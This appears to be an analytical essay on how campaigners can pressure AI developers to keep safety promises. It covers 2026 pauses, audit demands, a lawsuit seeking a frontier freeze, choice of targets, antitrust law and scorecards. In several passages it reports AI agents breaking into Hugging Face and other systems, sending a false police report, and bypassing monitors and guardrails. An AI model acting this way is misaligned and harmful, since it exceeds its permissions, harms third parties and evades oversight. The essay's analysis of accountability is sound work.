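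OpenAI's delay of Astra may still be useful to campaigners who work on broken promises. On 7 August OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level, at which its safety framework requires safeguards during development, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections. OpenAI appears to have kept a voluntary commitment even though this meant delaying a model, but it made the decision less than three weeks after learning what its agents had done to Hugging Face, so nobody can tell whether it would have been as careful otherwise. Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its commitment to pause, which shows that a developer can pause without having promised to.

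Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to attribute to an incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January. Amodei said the decision was proactive. He announced it only 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq, normally a bad time to tell investors that the next product will be late. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on its successors for the first 14 days after training.

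Campaigners may have helped to make slowing down respectable, but the delay also followed the summer's break-ins, the employees' letter and Amodei's public calls for a slower pace. Anthropic chose the length of the delay, said it would extend it if security wasn't good enough by January, and continued smaller-scale research in the meantime. None of the 2026 pauses has a history comparable to the Russell Athletic case, in which students made a specific demand and the company refused, then gave in with no disaster in between.

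## What to demand from an AI developer

Developers paused training several times in 2026, but they decided for themselves when to stop and for how long. Campaigners who want to influence those decisions have to turn their worries into a specific demand. A good demand is verifiable, meaning outsiders can tell whether the company has met it, and substantive, meaning that meeting it changes what the company builds or releases.

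### Why few demands are both

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Changes little | Publish a safety framework | Prioritise research on risks to society |
| Changes a lot | Release nothing more capable than today's models | Deploy a model only if it is safe |

Most promises that developers have kept belong in the top left of this grid. Outsiders can see what a company publishes and sells, but they can't see its training runs, its internal tests, or the meeting where managers decide that the test results are good enough. Those have far more effect on what the company builds.

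Cost also helps explain why the two properties don't always occur together. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer would lose $500 million if it were caught breaking a safety promise. Finishing a system card by release day costs $1 million, and everyone would notice if the card were missing, so the developer keeps that promise. Holding back an unsafe model for two months would cost $2 billion. If outsiders have a one in ten chance of discovering that the model was unsafe, breaking the promise to hold it back costs an expected $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money will break it.

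A developer that would gain $2 billion by breaking a safety promise, and lose $500 million if caught, would break it even if outsiders were certain to find out. Better wording can make a broken promise easier to detect, but campaigners would probably need a court, a regulator or a major incident to raise the penalty above $2 billion.

### Seven demands

| Demand | What outsiders can check | What it changes |
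|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists | Little by itself |
| Publish the system card on release day | The date | Little, unless the tests aren't finished |
| Allow outside testing before release | Whether the testers confirm it | A lot, if a bad result delays the release |
| Protect whistleblowers | The written policy, but not how managers behave | Nothing directly |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Whether they are there | Depends on what they can see and publish |
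| Set capability limits that halt training | The written limits, but not the test results | A lot, if the company obeys them |
| Stop development | New releases, but not internal training | Almost everything |

The first demand, that a developer publish a safety framework, is nearly obsolete because California now requires large developers to publish one. Campaigners can still ask for a better framework, though companies and their critics often disagree about what a framework's wording requires.

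Asking for the system card on release day sets a deadline, which the 2023 White House commitments did not. It also gives the developer a reason to finish its safety tests before release. But a developer in a hurry could meet the deadline with a card that has little detail, so the demand should also list what the card must contain.

A demand for outside testing is stronger if it specifies how long testers get with the model, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and whether they can publish without the company's approval. Without those terms, a developer could give testers a few days, forbid them to publish anything, and truthfully announce that outsiders had tested the model.

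Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company and can watch a model's training as it happens. They could make a capability limit much easier to verify, because someone independent would see the test results, though their presence doesn't make the model safer. Whistleblower protection also helps with verification. Former employees are already an important source of evidence. Common Dreams reports that a lawsuit filed in November 2026 cites several people who resigned from AI companies in protest, including David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI.

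A campaign that wins a capability limit without also winning access and whistleblower protection will have to take the company's word that no model has reached the limit. This is a good reason to ask for both early, even though neither changes much at first.

### Vague promises and the certifier

Companies prefer vague promises partly because a specific one can get them sued. Johnston had seen this with food companies, and in 2023 he worried that AI developers would offer only vague ones too. He thought their recent White House commitments were an example.

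AI campaigners often couldn't write a specific demand either. Johnston pointed out that to ask for outside audits, they would need to know what the audits were, who would carry them out and which models they would cover. Policy researchers were still working on these questions. Waiting for answers was also risky, because safeguards can become harder to introduce by the time anyone knows which ones work.

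His solution was an AI equivalent of G.A.P., the certifier whose future standard food companies had promised to meet in the chicken-breed pledges.

| Role | Chickens | AI in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Develops the options | Breeders such as Cooks Venture | Testing groups such as Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became METR |
| Decides which options are good enough | G.A.P. | Nobody |
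| Promises to use what the certifier approves | Food companies | Developers |

The certifier could be a non-profit or a government committee, as long as people trusted it and it had few conflicts of interest. Johnston said he didn't know the field well enough to be confident that this would help.

The proposal would let campaigners win a checkable promise before researchers had settled the details. But a company that agrees to a future standard doesn't know what it will cost, so it can easily make a promise that it is later tempted to break. The chicken pledges are a discouraging precedent. Companies have kept few of them, mainly because of the breed requirement.

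Johnston's wording also requires a developer only to run the tests and publish the results, so a model could fail every test and still go on sale. For the promise to have substance, the certifier would have to set a pass mark, and developers would have to agree not to release a model that missed it. Developers would then have a strong reason to lobby the certifier for easy tests.

Harris thought campaigners should watch for missing details, but he didn't think the gaps made campaigns much less promising. Johnston thought the gaps would make campaigns much less promising if nobody filled them.

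### Outside auditing by late 2026

The White House Accord of September 2026 is the nearest thing to an industry-wide promise of audits. Of Johnston's three questions, it answers what the auditors will look at, but not who they are or how they should test. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that the Accord has no mandatory timeline or sanction, so a company that hasn't yet hired an auditor can still claim to be keeping its promise.

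The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). The audited companies would therefore help write the rules for their own audits. Johnston wanted a certifier with few conflicts of interest. The clothing industry's experience with inspectors who depended on brands and suppliers for work suggests he was right.

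The main thing AI auditors lack is an agreed standard. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules that the company didn't write. An AI auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, but there is no generally accepted rule for how much testing is enough or how reliable a safeguard has to be.

Outside experts can still find serious problems, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had the skill to do an audit, but OpenAI decided how much of the incident they analysed.

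Campaigners could ask each signatory of the Accord to name its auditor by a certain date and publish a summary of the auditor's findings. This demand is fairly modest, since the company has already promised to pay for the audit and would be conceding only the publicity. Publishing the summary could still harm the company if the findings were bad. Outsiders could easily check whether the company had agreed to the demand and whether it had followed through.

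### The lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November 2026 the non-profits Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court. EconoTimes reports that they want two orders. One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones by themselves.

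The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems build better AI systems (recursive self-improvement);
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
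- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

According to Athrappully, the plaintiffs argue that these practices violate California's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of the community. The plaintiffs apply the idea to harm AI systems have already done and harm they might do in future.

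The plaintiffs' argument is easiest to follow for hacking, which is already illegal. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also describes a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs add that California law bars the companies from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

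The plaintiffs' case about future disasters relies heavily on the companies' own statements. They cite Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

As private plaintiffs, the groups must first show that they lost money or property to sue under this law. They claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian summary of Politico's reporting, describes the case as a test of whether groups can sue the developers of a technology that hasn't directly harmed them.

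The plaintiffs also cite SB 53, the California law that requires safety frameworks. This may not help them much, because the companies can reply that legislators chose to regulate development instead of banning it.

Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the plaintiffs will have a much harder time justifying a freeze. He objects that they equate not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it, and points out that people use aircraft and medicines even though nobody can predict them perfectly. But his comparison also helps the plaintiffs, since regulators have to approve a new drug or airliner before anyone can sell it. Before this suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that lawyers were doubtful about suing to prevent a future AI disaster.

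Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Florida had made a similar request in September, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI had responded that it wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". That objection will be harder to make against plaintiffs who sued five developers.

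A court order could also protect the companies from a different lawsuit. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Developers that agree to meet a demand for a joint slowdown therefore face a legal risk. They wouldn't need an agreement if a judge ordered all of them to stop.

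The freeze is harder to verify than it looks. Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model, but training happens in private. The court would also have to decide what "more capable" means for a model that is better at biology and worse at programming, and whether an unreleased system could count as the company's best on the day of filing. But a judge can order a company to hand over documents and punish it for disobeying, which campaigners acting alone can't do.

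Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, had sued OpenAI under the same law in September, 24 Chasa reports. It made a much narrower demand, asking the court to prohibit the use of OpenAI's technology to break into other people's computer systems. A judge could grant that without deciding whether AI might end civilisation. Tyler Whitmer, one of the group's lawyers, also represents the plaintiffs in the November case, so the same people can evidently pursue both narrow and sweeping demands.

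### Small wins or a freeze

Advocates disagree about whether to make narrow demands at all. The case for starting small comes largely from the cage-free campaigns, in which a pledge from one company helped win the next. A developer that agrees to publish its system cards on time also gives campaigners a specific promise to enforce. If they demand a worldwide halt, they may get nothing for years.

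People who want a halt worry that small wins make the AI race look respectable. A developer can advertise its system cards and auditors while it builds the systems that its critics want to stop, and politicians may conclude that the industry can regulate itself. The plaintiffs in the November suit argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products".

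The precedents partly support this worry. Gap and Hugo Boss each offered their own inspections in place of a binding agreement, and Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. But ten US states passed laws against cages or eggs from caged hens while food companies were making voluntary pledges, so small wins don't always prevent stronger rules. How a campaign ends may matter more than the size of its demand. Campaigners often reward a company with public praise, which it can use in its advertising. They could instead accept a system card, end that campaign, and say plainly that the company is still building something dangerous.

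The two kinds of group may even help each other. Harris found that radical organisations seem to increase support for more moderate ones. In 2023 Johnston noticed that AI groups such as PauseAI oddly combined radical demands with protests that were less confrontational than The Humane League's often were in its egg campaigns.

Advocates of a freeze also need someone to verify safety. In a press release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund calls for a freeze until "the technology is under control" and Americans have a say in its future. Deciding when a technology is under control is as hard as deciding when a model is safe to deploy. Without agreed tests, the companies could claim to have met that condition, and the plaintiffs would have no accepted way to prove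 them wrong.

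## Which developer to target, and whether rivals follow

Once campaigners have a demand, they have to decide which developer should receive it. They can choose in three main ways.

| Target | Reason to choose it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest company | It can't afford a long fight | Its concession may change very little |
| The laggard, furthest below industry practice | Its rivals already do what the campaigners want | The industry's standard stays where it was |
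| The leader | Rivals may copy its concession | It can afford to resist, and may already be the most careful |

Suppose a group has a 60 percent chance of winning against a small start-up, and a win would do 1 unit of good. It has only a 10 percent chance against the market leader, but a win there would do 10 units of good directly and another 10 through rivals that copied the leader. The expected benefit is 0.6 units for the start-up and 2 for the leader. But if the campaign against the leader costs five times as much, it achieves only 0.4 units for the same money, so the start-up is the better target. These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on whether rivals follow. If none did, the campaign against the leader would achieve only 0.2 units for the same money.

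### The Cognition campaign

The Midas Project first targeted a company that was both weak and a laggard. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) introduced the group and its first major campaign, against Cognition, on 13 June 2024. Cognition was a start-up founded in late 2023 that investors already valued at $2 billion. Its coding agent, Devin, can browse the web and write and run programs by itself.

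The Midas Project wanted Cognition to publish an industry-standard safety policy based on evaluations. As far as Johnston could tell, the company had published no safety policy at all, while nearly all the leading AI companies had at least announced one. He had emailed Cognition about this and got no reply. The group then asked supporters to sign a petition, share the campaign on social media, and email or call people who might influence the company.

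Johnston said Cognition made high-risk systems, was far behind on safety, and was too small to safely ignore a campaign. He expected campaigns against larger companies to take more resources to win, so he wanted to build supporters and a reputation before taking on the biggest developers. Animal groups had done the same, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's.

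A commenter objected that Cognition was more of a "wrapper", a company that builds products on other developers' models, and that any training it did probably used less than 1 percent of the computing power that had gone into the original model. The commenter thought much of the danger would come from developers using their own models internally for AI research, and that companies like Cognition would probably be bought or fade away. Johnston basically agreed that the developers of the underlying models mattered more. He chose Cognition mainly because he had to start relatively small.

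The demand still has a point despite the objection, because an agent that can run code on the internet can do harm that the same model couldn't do in a chat window. But a wrapper company can't decide whether its supplier trains a dangerous model, so even a complete victory over Cognition would have left the most important decisions to OpenAI and its rivals.

Cognition's products now use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as well as its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder ‘Devin’ Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026), and its users include Goldman Sachs and the US Army, Navy and Treasury. Cognition reported annualized revenue of $492 million in *More Devins in More Places*, published about two years after Devin's launch. The company is therefore a more important target than it was in 2024, but it can also ignore a petition much more easily.

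The campaign seems to have won a partial concession at best. The change log in Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* dates the first version to 4 September 2024, twelve weeks after Johnston's announcement. The current version forbids customers to use Devin for purposes such as spreading malware or scamming people, and encourages them to have humans review the code. It contains nothing about how Cognition tests its own products for dangerous capabilities, which the campaigners had asked about. Cognition doesn't mention the campaign in the policy, and may have needed rules for its customers anyway. By December 2025, Cognition still wasn't among the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared.

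One campaign isn't enough to show whether small laggards make good targets, and The Midas Project soon moved on from them. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Johnston discussed the group's investigation of OpenAI and how public pressure can work against much larger companies.

### Companies with something to lose

Earlier activists usually chose companies very different from Cognition. Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014) describes research by sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child on 151 large US clothing, textile and footwear companies between 1993 and 2000. Activists tended to target companies that were large, had prominent brands or good reputations. A company with all three traits was almost certain to become a target. Heavy reliance on foreign factories made surprisingly little difference, although nearly all the large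 companies could credibly be accused of benefiting from sweatshops.

Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that naming and shaming works only on companies that are "shamable". He thought a company made a poor target if it was little known, had little reputation in business, and had never promised to improve the world. Brayden King, whose boycott studies found that press attention helps campaigners win, added that activists sometimes ignore the worst companies for this reason.

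Laggards are hard to target because a company that has promised nothing can't be accused of breaking a promise. Johnston assumed that a small company couldn't ignore him, but Cognition sold a tool for programmers, and most of the public had no opinion of it that a campaign could damage.

But Bartley and Child studied which companies activists targeted, not which ones conceded. Activists may target famous brands because reporters will cover the story, whether or not the company is likely to concede. Still, these companies had something to lose. An earlier study by Bartley found that anti-sweatshop activism reduced sales for specialised clothing and shoe brands, and that major events hurt share prices at least for a while.

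Soule (2021) lists visibility, hypocrisy and receptivity as important factors in choosing a target. Anthropic fits all three better than Cognition does. It is famous, it has published detailed promises that outsiders can compare with its conduct, and its executives share many of the campaigners' fears. But if campaigners always choose such companies, they punish only those that made promises, and other developers could reasonably conclude that it's safer to promise nothing.

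### When untargeted organisations follow

The most useful study of how concessions spread is Briscoe, Gupta and Anner's research on the student campaign to make universities drop Russell Athletic's licences. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016) summarises that research. More than 75 major universities pledged to cut ties with Russell unless it reopened its Honduran factory, and many did so without activists targeting them.

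The students began with protests and sit-ins, which persuaded a few of the targeted universities. The organisers hoped others would give in early to avoid the same treatment, but most didn't. Administrators elsewhere told the researchers that universities shouldn't give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to a limited number of campuses to describe how the company had treated them. This worked much better, including at universities the workers didn't visit.

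Briscoe and colleagues think a university can more easily copy another's decision if the reasons for it also apply on its own campus. A sit-in gives one university's president a reason to act without giving presidents elsewhere any reason to think Russell did anything wrong. They still see a role for disruption early in a campaign, when it attracts attention and builds an audience for later evidence.

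The workers' tour came after the protests, so some of the later decisions may have been a delayed response to the protests or to the growing number of universities that had already acted. Administrators also have a reason to say that evidence, rather than threats, persuaded them. And threats do sometimes spread to a rival, as they did from Home Depot to Lowe's in the Rainforest Action Network's campaign.

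AI developers are also direct competitors, so even one that finds the evidence convincing may not be willing to act on it alone. A university that drops a sweatshirt supplier, by contrast, doesn't lose students to one that keeps it.

### How safety frameworks spread

A race to the top is competition in which one company's better conduct gives its rivals a reason to match or exceed it. In his announcement, Johnston credited animal groups with creating one among food companies, and he hoped to start another in AI. The term applies only if rivals act because the leader did. If a government asks ten companies for the same document and all ten write one, they have complied with a request, and the order in which they finish doesn't matter much.

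Safety frameworks are the best candidate for a case where rivals followed one developer. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied dangerous capabilities to safeguards in much the same way, so the later two probably owed something to Anthropic's. But the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

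Governments had more to do with the next wave of frameworks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, when the Seoul promises fell due, which suggests they were working to the deadline. The White House had also helped spread the 2023 commitments by convening the eight companies that joined that September.

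By December 2025, pressure from governments and competitors had led only twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories to publish a safety framework, even though each company could write its own. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, because the existence of a framework is weak evidence of how much a company has committed to do.

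Anthropic wrote the first framework without a campaign forcing it to. The episode suggests that a leader's example can give other companies and governments a model to copy, but it is weaker evidence that campaigners can start the same process by pressuring a reluctant leader.

### How the promises weakened

Companies can copy each other's exceptions too. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a clause saying it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

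These conditions are better than nothing, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets the least careful developer affect what OpenAI requires of itself.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. But Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower those requirements if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, so its promise to pause was never as unconditional as it sounded.

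Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic added safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Outsiders may learn more from these than from the old policy, but publishing them does not stop a training run.

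The new condition is also hard to satisfy. A company with a large lead can pause without falling behind, but by September 2026 several developers were releasing models of fairly similar ability within weeks of each other. If that continues, Anthropic may never have a lead large enough to oblige it to stop.

### Why cheap steps spread and costly ones unravel

Let *s* be the share of a developer's rivals that have taken some safety step. If the developer holds out, it suffers *s* × *B* in damage to its reputation, because it looks worse as more of its rivals act. If it takes the step, it pays the direct cost *C*, plus (1 − *s*) × *L* in business lost to rivals that haven't. It takes the step if

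*sB* ≥ *C* + (1 − *s*)*L*

In a hypothetical industry of five developers, publishing a safety report costs a developer $1 million and loses it no customers, and being the only one without a report does it $10 million of damage. A long pause costs a developer $200 million directly and up to $2 billion in lost business, and being the only one that refuses to pause does it $800 million of damage. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

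| Rivals that have acted | Report: hold out | Report: publish | Pause: hold out | Pause: join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,200 |
| 1 of 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 200 | 1,700 |
| 2 of 4 | 5 | 1 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3 of 4 | 7.5 | 1 | 600 | 700 |
| 4 of 4 | 10 | 1 | 800 | 200 |

Once one developer publishes a report, publishing costs each of the others less than refusing. A campaign therefore needs only one concession, which it could get by adding slightly more than $1 million to the first developer's cost of refusing. So the best target for a demand that costs little to meet is the company its rivals watch most closely.

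With the pause, by contrast, no developer wants to join until all four rivals have, and if one drops out, the other four each do better by resuming too. To make one developer pause alone, campaigners would have to threaten it with $2.2 billion of harm. Choosing a different target doesn't solve this problem, because the cost of pausing depends on what the other four developers do.

The pauses of 2026 don't contradict this, since they were short and partial enough to keep *L* small. The model assumes that developers care only about money, which isn't true of some of their executives. But OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's new condition both make a developer's restraint depend on its rivals, as *s* does in the formula.

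### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post made no commitment.

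This is about as close to a race to the top as AI developers have come. OpenAI was responding directly to a competitor, and no government had set a deadline. It also fits the formula, since admitting a few evaluators is a very small burden for a developer compared with delaying a model. Coordinating on pace would demand far more of a developer than admitting evaluators, and neither company could promise it alone.

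OpenAI promised only to match Anthropic. The value of both pledges depends on the terms on which the evaluators work. If Anthropic accepts strict terms, campaigners can ask OpenAI to honour its promise by accepting the same ones, but if Anthropic's terms are weak, OpenAI can easily match them. It therefore makes sense to target Anthropic first for this demand, even though it volunteered.

The White House Accord, signed seventeen days later, committed more companies to some kind of outside scrutiny, but the promise was weaker because its auditors don't have to be embedded.

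### Antitrust law

If developers will stick to a costly step only when all of them take it, the obvious solution is for them to agree on it, but that could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to delay better products is the kind of agreement it is meant to prevent.

Concern for safety is a weak defence for an agreement to restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that a defendant can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress can make an exception on those grounds. An agreement to slow AI development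 because racing is dangerous would face the same objection.

Antitrust law lets companies copy each other as long as each decides independently. That distinction will probably matter in the suit accusing four developers of coordinating a slowdown. The labs endorsed a slower pace at nearly the same time, which looks suspicious, but executives can react quickly to a rival's public essay without a secret deal. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement. Even if they fail, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with competitors.

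Developers can still cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to advance safety research, develop best practices and share information with lawmakers and others. Sharing a method for testing models is much less risky than agreeing on when to release them. Companies can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, since courts generally protect joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims.

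Campaigners could try to get each developer to promise to pause if the others do, which would remove the fear of going first. But if a group carries such promises between competitors, a court might see it as helping them reach an agreement. It's safer to make the same public demand of each company separately, and to ask lawmakers for anything that only works if all the companies do it.

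## Watchdogs that check developers against their own promises

The simplest demand campaigners can make of an individual developer is that it keep its own promises. They don't have to design a standard or persuade the company to accept one, because it has already published its own. They only have to show that its conduct falls short, which they can do mostly by reading.

### How the method works

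A watchdog starts by saving a copy of the promise and recording its date, since companies edit their web pages. It then turns the promise into questions anyone can answer from public documents. For example, companies promised the White House in 2023 that they would publish a report on every significant new model. A watchdog could ask whether a company published the report, how many days after the release it did so, and whether the report covers the model's limitations. A careful watchdog chooses its questions before it looks at what any company did, so that it can't pick the ones that will embarrass a company it dislikes.

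A watchdog checks the public record against a developer's promises and asks the company to explain any gap. If the explanation isn't convincing, the watchdog publishes its findings and takes them to a reporter or a regulator. The Midas Project keeps a running record of changes to developers' safety policies and violations of them on a website called Watchtower, according to Gallagher's article for the group, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group also compiled the OpenAI Files, a long investigation of that company.

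Watchdogs' work raises *d* in the earlier calculation, the chance that outsiders notice a broken promise. It has much less effect on *P*, the penalty a company faces if exposed, which depends on who reads the findings and what they can do to the company.

### Three scorecards

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for companies to produce their safety frameworks. It compared the public policies of the sixteen original signatories with each component of the promise they had made in Seoul. The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen had fallen short on at least one component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-minus. Even the better policies had vague thresholds for when a risk becomes intolerable.

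As with the cage-free counts, some of the companies that fell short were just late. xAI had published only a draft that was mostly placeholders, and it published a fuller version six months later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published the same year, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed rubric for the eight commitments and used it to score the sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero.

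The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies regardless of what they have promised. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The experts used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's.

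| Scorecard | Companies | Measured against | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul tracker, February 2025 | 16 | The Seoul promise | Anthropic, B-minus | Six Fs |
| White House scoring, August 2025 | 16 | The 2023 promises | OpenAI, 83% | Average 53% |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 | Experts' view of good practice | Anthropic and OpenAI, C-plus | Google DeepMind a C, the other five in the D range |

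### Why the scores differ

OpenAI scored higher than Anthropic on the White House promises but lower on the Seoul promise. Both results can be right because the promises cover different things. The White House promises include rewarding people who report flaws and labelling AI-generated pictures, while the Seoul promise is almost entirely about catastrophic risks.

A total score can also hide a company's failure on the commitment a reader cares about most. If the eight White House commitments counted equally, a company could do nothing to protect its model weights and still score 87.5 percent by meeting the other seven.

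Scoring companies only on their promises also exempts those that didn't sign. xAI never joined the 2023 commitments, so it couldn't break them. DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't signed the Seoul commitments. The Index can still give all three a bad grade, but that grade reflects the panel's opinion of what a responsible developer should do, which a company can reject more easily than its own words. The Institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, and The Midas Project campaigns against some of the companies it grades. This doesn't make their scores wrong, but it's a good reason for them to publish their criteria and evidence.

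### What public documents leave out

None of these scorecards reveals much about what companies do in private. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, which may mean that all of them are careless, or that some keep their security measures secret to avoid helping thieves.

Public reports also cover only some of what goes wrong. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most of the results weren't public, and the incidents weren't known to have caused tangible harm. OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior".

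A good safety report doesn't prove that the company is careful, either. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety official, led the writing of the reports published with OpenAI's major launches, and scorers would have given the company credit for publishing them. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* recounts that he resigned in 2026 and wrote that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. He thought people should look beyond specific rules to the companies' culture.

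### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a card once the model was ready for general use. But Google had already made the model available to the very large number of people using its free chatbot.

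The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, Google added a much fuller account that mentioned outside testers without naming them.

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, then organised an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. TIME reported in August that the signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports and to disclose which governments and outside groups had tested its models.

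Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It also named some of its outside testers. But it told TIME that the Institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

The letter can't have caused Google to publish the card, which came out four months earlier. Press criticism may have sped up its publication, but Google had already said it would publish one. The letter did bring out when the British government saw the model, which nobody outside had been able to establish. It didn't secure the timetable, the part of the demand that would have governed later releases.

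Whether Google broke a promise is arguable. The 2023 commitment to publish reports has no deadline, and the Seoul text has exceptions. A company can also claim that a model it calls experimental hasn't really been released yet. The parliamentarians had a stronger case that Google went against the purpose of the commitments, because a safety report is much less useful once the public has been using the model for a month.

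A similar dispute broke out the next winter. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance, so The Midas Project asked where they were. Gallagher writes that a spokesperson first said the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. That would fit the jump in the score, but Google had said otherwise and outsiders can't check.

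### How SB 53 makes a framework binding

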